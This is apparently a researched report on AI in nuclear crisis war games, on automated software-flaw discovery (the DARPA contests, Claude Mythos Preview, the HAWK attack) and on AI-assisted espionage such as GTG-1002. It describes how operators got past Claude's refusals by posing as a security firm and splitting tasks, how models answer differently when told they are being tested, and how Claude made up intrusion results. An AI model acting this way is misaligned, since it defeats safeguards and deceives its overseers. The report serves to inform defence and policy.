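In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of two invented nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself, for a total of 21 games.

On every turn, each side assessed the crisis and predicted the other's move. It then announced what it intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. There were 30 choices, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. A choice at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme.

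In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use. The table shows how often each model reached three levels. A game that a model played against itself counts twice, once for each side.

| Model | Tactical use or higher | Strategic threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
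| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 95 per cent figure probably overstates actual nuclear use. It covers every choice from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two that are threats of all-out attack. Models made such threats three times before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so up to three of the 20 games behind the figure may have involved threats alone. Accidents may explain some of the others. *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, King's College London's own summary, understates the threats by giving 95 per cent as the share of scenarios that included them. Payne found nuclear threats or posturing in every game.

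All-out war happened three times, and only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in another, but accidents turned both into all-out war.

Claude often justified escalation by appealing to its reputation. In one game it wrote that "accepting their territorial gains would trigger cascade effects globally". Gemini threatened the enemy's cities, writing "we either win together or perish together". GPT-5.2 described its tactical strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". Human strategists have made similar arguments since the 1950s, and the models may have learned these arguments from the strategists' writing. Rivera and colleagues suspect that models escalate because the academic literature has more on how nations escalate than on how they stop, but they have not tested this.

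GPT-5.2 behaved very differently depending on whether the game had a deadline. It reached the nuclear-use level in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Without a deadline, it also lost all four of its games against other models, partly because they began to predict that it would not retaliate. With a deadline, it won six out of eight. A model that always advises restraint could therefore also harm the state using it, if an enemy comes to expect that restraint.

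### Did the games reward escalation?

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Civilian deaths did not affect the score. Threatening all-out nuclear attack gained much more territory once a side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one.

No model chose any of the eight forms of concession, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming". But conceding usually meant losing territory. One scenario also included a warning that backing down would drive away allies, and another included the statement "Success requires decisive nuclear action". The models could not see the numerical values of their choices, but they could see which moves had gained territory.

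The effect of deadlines is also hard to isolate, because the games with deadlines had different stories, such as an imminent enemy attack or a plot to overthrow the government. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes a cleaner test, in which models repeatedly chose between peace and attack. When the game had a fixed number of rounds, war broke out every time, as game theory predicts. In the last round, neither side has any future cooperation to protect, so both expect an attack. That gives them a reason to attack one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

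*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave models an even stronger incentive to launch. Nine models advised a nuclear-armed country facing an opponent without nuclear weapons. They were instructed to win and told that a launch would guarantee victory without retaliation. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-Max launched in every English run, even when their side was already winning. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent of runs when its side was losing, but never when its side was level or ahead.

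An adviser whose only goal was to win would always launch in this game, so the result is better evidence of following a narrow goal than of preferring war. This still matters for real advice, because staff could give a model a military objective and forget to tell it what the country would not sacrifice for it.

Small changes in wording also made a large difference. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of English runs but only 17 per cent of Japanese ones. In a separate test with its side already winning, telling it to reason in Japanese cut its launch rate from 93 to 37 per cent, even though the rest of the prompt was in English. Its reasoning in Japanese often mentioned moral costs, which the prompt did not mention. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

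### Do models know it is only a game?

A model might choose nuclear war more readily because it identifies the crisis as fictional. Some evidence supports this. Several of the models Touchent tested, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but answered when the question was presented as a move in a board game. A minister who asked directly might therefore get a refusal. But armed forces use war games to prepare for crises, so their staff might present the question as a game without intending to avoid a refusal.

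Tests can also make models look more peaceful than they are. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios differed in the chance of success, public support, civilian and military casualties, and economic cost. In half the runs, the prompt began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

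That sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and the rating fell for every model. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the strongest influence on 17 of the 20 models; with it, civilian casualties had the strongest influence on 12. A government that evaluated a model under obvious test conditions could therefore get much more cautious answers than its staff would in daily use.

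### Less nuclear use, many more threats

Nuclear use was much rarer in a test without scores or a winner. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models on nuclear policy. International relations experts wrote the 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers to the escalation scenarios. Nuclear threats were more common, and threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

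The country that the models were advising affected their recommendations more than added warnings about its survival did. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. This difference isn't necessarily bias, since some countries rely on nuclear threats more than others. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's existence and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek, but made no significant difference for five of the eight models.

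The answers were also inconsistent. The researchers asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer every time on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others.

Someone could exploit the variation in a model's answers. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five when asked about a particular crisis. An aide who wants that recommendation and asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one such answer to show the minister.

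Scale AI produced the benchmark with a Washington think tank. The company has also worked on military decision systems for the US government, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. But the team published its questions and the models' answers, so outsiders can check them.

### Advice without authority

There is no public evidence that any state has given a language model authority over nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but is concerned that models already advise human strategists and influence their discussions.

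An adviser can influence a decision without having the power to make it. If a model drafts three options and all of them involve force, a president who picks the mildest still uses force. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options on a sample of escalation questions, the models did so 19 per cent of the time. They often suggested a combination instead, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A short list of options can therefore exclude advice that the model would otherwise have given.

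Automation bias could make leaders trust a model too much, as it may have done with the Patriot crews. But a cabinet usually has more time than an air defence crew and can hear from ambassadors and generals who disagree. A model's advice could plausibly change what a human crisis team decides, but these experiments did not measure whether it does.

### What human players do

According to Rivera and colleagues, people in similar war games and in real crises tend to be more cautious and de-escalate more than the language models did. Lamparth and colleagues report that when the US military first tried replacing human players with computer models, long before language models, the games involved more nuclear use. Both points suggest that software raises the risk of escalation, but neither rests on a comparison of people and language models in the same nuclear game.

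The direct comparisons are less clear. Payne describes the models in the Taiwan game as significantly more aggressive than the experts, but Lamparth and colleagues conclude only that they can be more aggressive. The experts were often aggressive too. Among teams that took de-escalatory action in the first half, 65 per cent of the expert teams took aggressive action in the second, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. There were so few human teams that the gap between the experts and GPT-4 could be due to chance.

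*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with American graduate students in four training exercises, including one on Taiwan and one on Greenland. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16 and 33 per cent, about what random choice would produce, since each question had three to six options.

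Low agreement between the models and the students does not show that the models are reckless, because two groups of students might also have disagreed with each other. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, but the increase was larger for the models.

For nuclear crises, there is no comparison between models and people. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to their questions. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which describes a Greenland crisis game with eight models, identifies testing a matched group of human players as the most useful next step. Real leaders have not used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but they faced real consequences, and nobody knows how often experts would use one in a game under Payne's rules. If experts did so in nine games out of ten, his result would mostly reflect the design of the game, whereas a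 rate of one in ten would be strong evidence that the models are more dangerous advisers than people.

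## From the Cyber Grand Challenge to Claude Mythos Preview: machines that find software flaws

Machines and human hackers have competed directly since 2016, and hacking is easier to score than crisis advice because an exploit either works or fails. Hacking therefore has a better-documented baseline than targeting or diplomacy, although most of the evidence comes from contests and laboratories rather than real networks.

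### Testing software before language models

Programmers have long used computers to look for flaws in software. The simplest method, fuzzing, feeds a program many random or slightly altered inputs and records which ones crash it. Fuzzing can run day and night, but it often misses flaws that appear only under rare conditions. If a program fails only when a file contains one particular 12-digit number, a fuzzer that tries 100,000 random numbers a second would need nearly four months, on average, to hit it.

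Another method, symbolic execution, treats the input as the unknown in an equation and calculates which values lead to each part of the program. It could find the 12-digit number almost at once. It works less well when a program has many possible routes. Thirty yes-or-no decisions in a row can produce more than a billion routes, and large programs contain many thousands of decisions.

Both methods mostly detect crashes and similar faults. If an online shop shows one customer another customer's invoice, nothing crashes. To recognise the flaw, a tester has to know what the shop should have done, so the tester usually had to be a person.

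### The Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016

In 2013 DARPA launched a contest to see whether a machine could do everything from finding a software flaw to fixing it without human help. Seven systems reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. They played 96 rounds in a little over nine hours for nearly $4 million in prizes, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*.

The contest was a form of capture the flag, in which hackers protect their own software and attack their rivals' copies. Each system had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, patch its own copies and prove that it could break its rivals' copies. The programs were much simpler than ordinary software, able to make only seven kinds of request to the operating system, while a normal program can make hundreds. A patch that stopped a program from working badly hurt a system's score, because the score was multiplied by a measure of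 availability, as Communications of the ACM explains.

The winner, Mayhem, scored 270,042 points to the runner-up's 262,036. It used symbolic execution and won despite crashing more than halfway into the tournament, as Zurier (2016) reported in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*.

Mayhem then entered the capture-the-flag tournament at DEF CON, a hacker convention, against 14 human teams. The organisers, Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016), adopted DARPA's simplified format so that a machine could play. Mayhem came last with 72,047 points, less than 2 per cent behind the next team, and had overtaken human teams many times during the game. The winning team scored 113,555, 58 per cent more than Mayhem.

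DARPA (2016) claimed only "proof of principle" for defence at machine speed. That was fair, because full automation had worked on simplified software and the best human experts still performed much better.

### The AI Cyber Challenge, 2025

DARPA's next contest, which ran from 2023 to 2025, used real open-source projects written in C and Java. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, describes the entries as fully autonomous systems that use language models to find and patch flaws. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in software with 54 million lines of code.

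The seven teams' systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent). They submitted a patch in 45 minutes on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. Older reports of the final give 77 and 61 per cent because DARPA at first counted 70 planted flaws. DARPA's corrected announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), still describes the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws that the teams identified, but they patched 80 per cent of those.

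The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 of them in Java projects and six in C. They produced patches for 11 of the Java flaws but none of the C flaws. DARPA then paid the finalists to keep searching important open-source software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 more vulnerabilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, which is not the cost of finding one flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts a proof that a flaw exists, a patch and a verdict on a bug report as separate successes, and several teams could score on the same flaw. The teams spent $359,000 on computing and found 72 distinct flaws, planted and real, or about $5,000 per flaw. Someone running a single system would not pay for the same search seven times, so the cost in practice probably lies between the two figures. Neither includes the engineers'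 time. Software companies pay outsiders between hundreds and hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a flaw, so even $5,000 is modest beside the larger rewards.

The contest does not show how many of the 54 flaws older tools would have found alone, because every team also used language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reports that the top two teams combined the models with older methods such as fuzzing, while the third, Theori, relied mostly on the models. The teams together spent $82,000 on language models, less than a quarter of their computing costs.

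The models' contribution to patching is clearer, because a fuzzer can't write a fix. Trail of Bits (2025), which came second, says its system made more than 100,000 requests to language models and submitted the contest's largest patch, of more than 300 lines. In 2016, Mayhem only had to repair small programs.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities in almost any software. It considered the model dangerous enough to restrict access through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure critical software. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its own results, so Anthropic is not the only source of evidence.

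The AI Security Institute used two kinds of test to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview. The first is a set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in one system. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73 per cent of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

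The second is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, from looking around to taking full control. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, the first time any model had done so, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on another range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system.

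Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the AI Security Institute's first tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the institute's own *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers the later tests.

| Model | Expert exercises | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 73% | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
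| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Not reported | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The small differences in this table mean little. When the institute compared Mythos Preview directly with GPT-5.5 on the expert exercises, Mythos Preview scored slightly lower, at 68.6 per cent. With only ten attempts each, the difference between six completions and three could also be luck. The later version's success on "Cooling Tower" is better evidence of improvement, because no model had finished that range before.

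The institute also estimates the length of task that models can handle, measured by the time a human expert would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did better than either trend predicted, but the institute can't say by how much, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more and both models solved nearly all of them.

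### Tests on real software

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, because someone chose them knowing they could be found. The security company Irregular avoids this problem by planting no flaws and giving models an objective, such as breaking into a current commercial product. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 30 per cent of the medium ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 and 15 per cent, respectively. Because Sol did no better on the easy challenges than on the medium ones, the difficulty labels are only a rough guide.

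Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Astra's successes involved browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, one with extra protections switched on.

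OpenAI's own test was more worrying, because within 12 hours Astra found unknown flaws in an operating system and wrote a working exploit against its hardened core. The exploit only gives more control to someone who already has access to the computer. OpenAI reported the flaws and is withholding the product's name while users may still lack patches. The company also said that Astra had reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get the strongest capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

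### What an undefended network leaves unknown

The British ranges had no security staff watching for intruders and no software to block them, and a model could set off alarms without penalty. Each attack also began with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself.

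Even a small risk of detection adds up over a long attack. If each of the 32 steps had a 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm that got the intruder thrown out, an intruder would get through all 32 only 19 per cent of the time. A model that completes the undefended range in six attempts out of ten would then complete the defended one in about 12 per cent of attempts. If the risk were 1 per cent per step, its success rate would be about 43 per cent. Nobody has published the real detection rate, and a model might behave more quietly if alarms mattered.

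A 12 per cent success rate would still be dangerous if an attacker could try many networks. Out of 100 similar companies, about 12 would lose control of their systems. A ministry with good monitoring might be fairly safe while its smaller suppliers were not.

The tests could also understate what models can do. The institute limited each attempt on a range to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Performance was still rising at that limit, and a state could pay for more tokens.

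The UK government, which is trying out these models for its own defence, has likewise cautioned that tests in artificial environments reveal only a limited amount about real use. Some sceptics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of tests. That undermines the idea that Mythos Preview was unique, but it also means that two companies had reached this level within weeks of each other. Real intrusions, such as GTG-1002's espionage campaign of 2025, are better evidence of what happens outside a laboratory.

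### Reading for meaning, long tasks and cost

Unlike Mayhem, a language model can read code, comments and documentation together and infer what the programmer intended. It can therefore detect that the shop's invoice page never checks who is requesting an invoice, even though the page runs without errors. It can also explain the problem and propose a repair. Fuzzing is still useful, partly because it can confirm that a flaw the model flags is real.

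The newer systems can also keep working over many steps, which was Mythos Preview's main gain over Claude Opus 4.6 on the 32-step range. This matters because finding one flaw seldom gives an attacker control of a network, and much of the skill in an intrusion is deciding what to do after something fails. The AI Security Institute thinks such skill is a by-product of general improvement in programming and independent work, The Decoder reports. If so, it would be hard for a company to improve a programming assistant without also making it better at hacking.

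Cost matters most for targets that nobody used to think were worth a week of an expert's time. Intelligence services already had people who could find serious flaws in phones and operating systems, so a model mainly helps them find more. A weaker state or a criminal group gains more, if it can get a model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were six to ten months behind the best models on the AI Security Institute's cyber tests in 2025, and the gap had narrowed by early 2026. That comparison predates Mythos Preview, so the gap may have widened again.

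### The attack on HAWK

Most of the flaws so far were programming mistakes. Mythos Preview had found some in encryption software, where programmers had implemented sound methods badly. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that the model had also found a weakness in the mathematics of a method, which careful programming could not have prevented.

The method, HAWK, produces digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or software update comes from its supposed sender. Its designers, who include researchers at Leiden University, built it to resist quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The US standards agency, NIST, was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

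Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found an attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack uses a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure that nobody had exploited. For the smallest version of HAWK, it reduces the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million, and takes a few hours to run. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, and short keys were much of its appeal.

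HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2026). Their confirmation makes this one of the best-supported results in the field. Anyone can also run the published code to check whether it recovers a key.

Human cryptographers had broken candidate standards before, including one called SIKE, which a laptop could then defeat in an hour. The difference this time was that the model worked quickly and its supervisor did not specialise in this kind of cryptography. The supervisor, an Anthropic researcher with a background in theoretical computer science, mostly gave advice on managing the project. The result helped defenders because nobody was using HAWK yet.

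Mythos Preview also made the best attack on a weakened form of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data, 200 to 800 times faster. AES itself is safe, because the weakened form has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten and the attack would need an impossibly large number of encrypted messages. The model at first declined to try, on the grounds that improvement was impossible, and a researcher had to press it to continue. It then found the attack in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. If models produce many such results, there will be too few people who can check them.

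### Secrets held by companies

On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers. The NSA also listed older methods to remove, but did not state that anyone had broken them.

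Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported these to the government and restricted access to them, and would not disclose their methods or the dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

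Outsiders can't check any of this as they could the HAWK attack, but there is some independent support. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's NCSC, called the discovery new and valid, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

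The findings are also separate from research Anthropic published a few days earlier on how a quantum computer might attack lattice cryptography, which some of the new post-quantum standards use. Anthropic said that work had no practical consequences yet but lowered its long-term confidence in some of these methods. The NSA has left the standards unchanged, so organisations are moving to them while researchers are still testing them.

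A mathematical weakness in an encryption method is harder to deal with than a programming mistake. A company can patch its own program, but everyone who uses a weak encryption method has to replace it, sometimes along with the hardware. Replacing it doesn't protect messages that an adversary has already copied, and the NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that thieves could steal a new code-breaking method from the AI companies.

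Governments have guarded such knowledge for generations, and the NSA does much of its code-breaking with classified tools. It lost control of one secret when the Shadow Brokers published the exploit later used in WannaCry. Private companies now hold comparable secrets and are largely responsible for their own security. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work, and that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew.

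The government has asked the companies to pause this research, but it is unclear whether they all did. AFP took the joint statement as a sign that testing continues (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, Khaleej Times, 2026). The companies argue that slowing down would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. Their own experience partly supports this, since two rival laboratories made such discoveries separately. A Chinese laboratory with a comparable model might also find such weaknesses without stealing anything.

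## GTG-1002: a state espionage campaign run largely by an AI model

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers. The company spent the next ten days tracing the activity, banning accounts and warning victims. In November it blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

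State hackers had been breaking into such organisations for decades, using scripts for much of the repetitive work. Hackers were already using language models too, but in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, explained that in March 2025 the company was still seeing hackers copy text back and forth from a chatbot. GTG-1002 had the model carry out most of the intrusion.

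### How the campaign worked

Before attacking anyone, the operators built a framework, ordinary software that divided each intrusion into small tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude and tracked the results. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with hacking, so the operators pretended to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Each task also looked harmless on its own.

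Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases:

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped each target's systems | Reviewed the findings |
| Finding a way in | Looked for vulnerabilities, wrote and tested exploits | Approved the break-in |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and worked out what they opened | Approved their use and access to the most sensitive systems |
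| Taking data | Extracted data and sorted it by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Documented every step | Apparently passed the access on to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each attack. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on a database and a person spent five to twenty minutes.

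Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. A false password is easy to detect by trying it, but it takes more knowledge to tell whether a document is secret or whether the model overlooked a better one.

### What "80 to 90 per cent" measures

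The best-known claim about the campaign is that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic's full report applies the figure to "tactical work", the individual steps of an intrusion, while its shorter announcement applies it to the whole campaign. The company based the estimate on the number, speed and pattern of requests to Claude, but did not publish a method for counting or weighting the steps. Weighting would affect the figure because a five-minute decision about which ministry to attack may matter more than four hours of scanning.

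The figure also seems to leave out the framework, which people built. Klein called that the hardest part of the whole system.

The figure also doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't show who or what would have done the work without Claude. Suppose an intrusion has 100 steps and Claude carries out 85. If ordinary scripts could already handle 60 of them, people used to do the other 40 and now do 15, so Claude saves them 25 steps. If scripts could handle only 20, Claude saves them 65. Claude's share is 85 per cent either way. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, made much the same objection, that outsiders still do not know which tasks AI sped up and which ones standard tools could have done.

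Klein's estimate that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people is closer to a measure of uplift. Calculating the labor saved would also require knowing how many people GTG-1002 employed and how long they spent on the framework.

Anthropic's announcement first put the peak at thousands of requests per second, which the company corrected a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. The corrected rate is still too fast for someone typing, so it supports the claim that software was running the steps, though ordinary scanning programs are faster.

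The group's working hours suggest that it still depended on people. According to Klein, it mostly operated from 9am to 6pm and took weekends off, though software could have run all night. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that the campaign looked like "a hybrid model", with AI coordinating the work under human direction. The human approvals in Anthropic's account fit that description.

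### What outsiders could check

Anthropic published no indicators of compromise for GTG-1002. Investigators usually publish these details, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, so other organisations can check whether the same group has attacked them. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, regards their absence as the main gap in Anthropic's report. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont also complained that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that defenders could already detect them.

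Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has agreements. This helps those partners, but everyone else has to rely on the company's account.

Anthropic agrees that the tools were common, reporting that the group relied overwhelmingly on free security-testing software. It finds this worrying because other groups can get the same software. Both sides could be right, since a well-monitored company might have detected every tool GTG-1002 used even if the group needed far fewer people with AI to attack 30 companies at once.

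Critics also pointed to the small number of successes, which Murray thinks Claude's false claims might explain. If a "handful" means five, the group broke into about one in six of its 30 targets. Nobody has published a success rate for human teams against similar targets, so it is hard to say whether that is poor. A lower success rate can also be acceptable if labour costs fall enough. Suppose ten people could break into ten of the 30 organisations, and one person with a model could break into five. The person with the model would have half as many successes as the team, but five times as many per person. Anthropic also banned the accounts while the campaign was under way, so the group might have achieved more with more time.

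Anthropic has "high confidence" that the Chinese state was involved, but most of the evidence is private. Klein mentioned overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, targets that would suit China's Ministry of State Security, and a pause during a Chinese holiday, and said other evidence could not be made public. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking groups and their methods, more cautiously describes the group as having a "likely China nexus".

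Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker could watch them, and suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. A simpler explanation is that American models were better and the group expected to get away with it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes another China-linked group using software to pool accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models, an effort that would make little sense if that group wanted to be caught.

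There is therefore good evidence that someone used Claude for most of the steps in real intrusions, especially since Anthropic published the account even though it embarrassed the company. Estimates of how much the group gained over older methods still come largely from Anthropic.

### Criminals with a zero-day

In May 2026 Google reported the first zero-day exploit it believed hackers had developed with AI. These hackers were criminals who planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular program for managing computer systems, but the attacker still needed a valid password. Google warned the program's maker and thinks it may have stopped the criminals in time. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' own mistakes probably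 also hindered them, and a patch is now available.

Google based its "high confidence" that the criminals had used an AI model on the exploit's code, which was full of textbook-style explanations and included an invented severity score. A criminal would have little reason to write such a score by hand. Google does not claim to have seen the criminals' exchanges with a model, and it doesn't think they used its own model, Gemini.

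That is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked the model to write it. Google's case that AI also helped find the flaw depends more on the type of flaw. The programmer had required a second check, then added an exception that undermined it. Fuzzing would probably miss such a contradiction, but a language model could notice it.

John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, expects more such exploits exist. "If criminals are doing it, then state actors with significant resources probably are too," Hultquist wrote, as quoted in California Insider's *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says*. This is a reasonable inference, though not an observation. Hultquist's group did observe APT45, a North Korean group, sending a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known vulnerabilities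 and test exploits for them.

### Russian spies, Chinese students and a lone activist

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Unlike the GTG-1002 report, it includes indicators of compromise for several cases. Microsoft had also described part of the main espionage case two months earlier.

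In that case a Russian-speaking operator, whom Anthropic links to the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operator was particularly interested in drones, and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole the development software for a drone's vision system. AI agents also checked whether security products could detect the operator's malicious programs, and rewrote any that were detected. Defenders used to gain time by circulating a description of each new program, which forced the attacker to build another. Anthropic thinks capable attackers can now get past new detections faster than defenders produce them, "at least in theory".

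A group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, had agents search for flaws in security products and network equipment, even while the operators were away. The search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Claude had made false claims of success before, so some of these may not have been real, but the operators confirmed several flaws in their own laboratory. Anthropic calls this an espionage operation but does not name a state sponsor. The operators concentrated their hands-on intrusions on victims inside China.

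A single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media, think tanks and their suppliers. Using access to Claude stolen from paying customers, the activist got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets. One result was a set of websites where people could look up supporters of a political movement by name.

According to Anthropic, none of these operations depended on an entirely new technique. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them, and in several of the most serious intrusions a person directed every step.

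Anthropic chose these cases because they were unusual. In a separate study, it examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, about two-thirds had used AI to write malicious software, but only 6.5 per cent had used it to help them move through a network they had broken into.

### Who gains more

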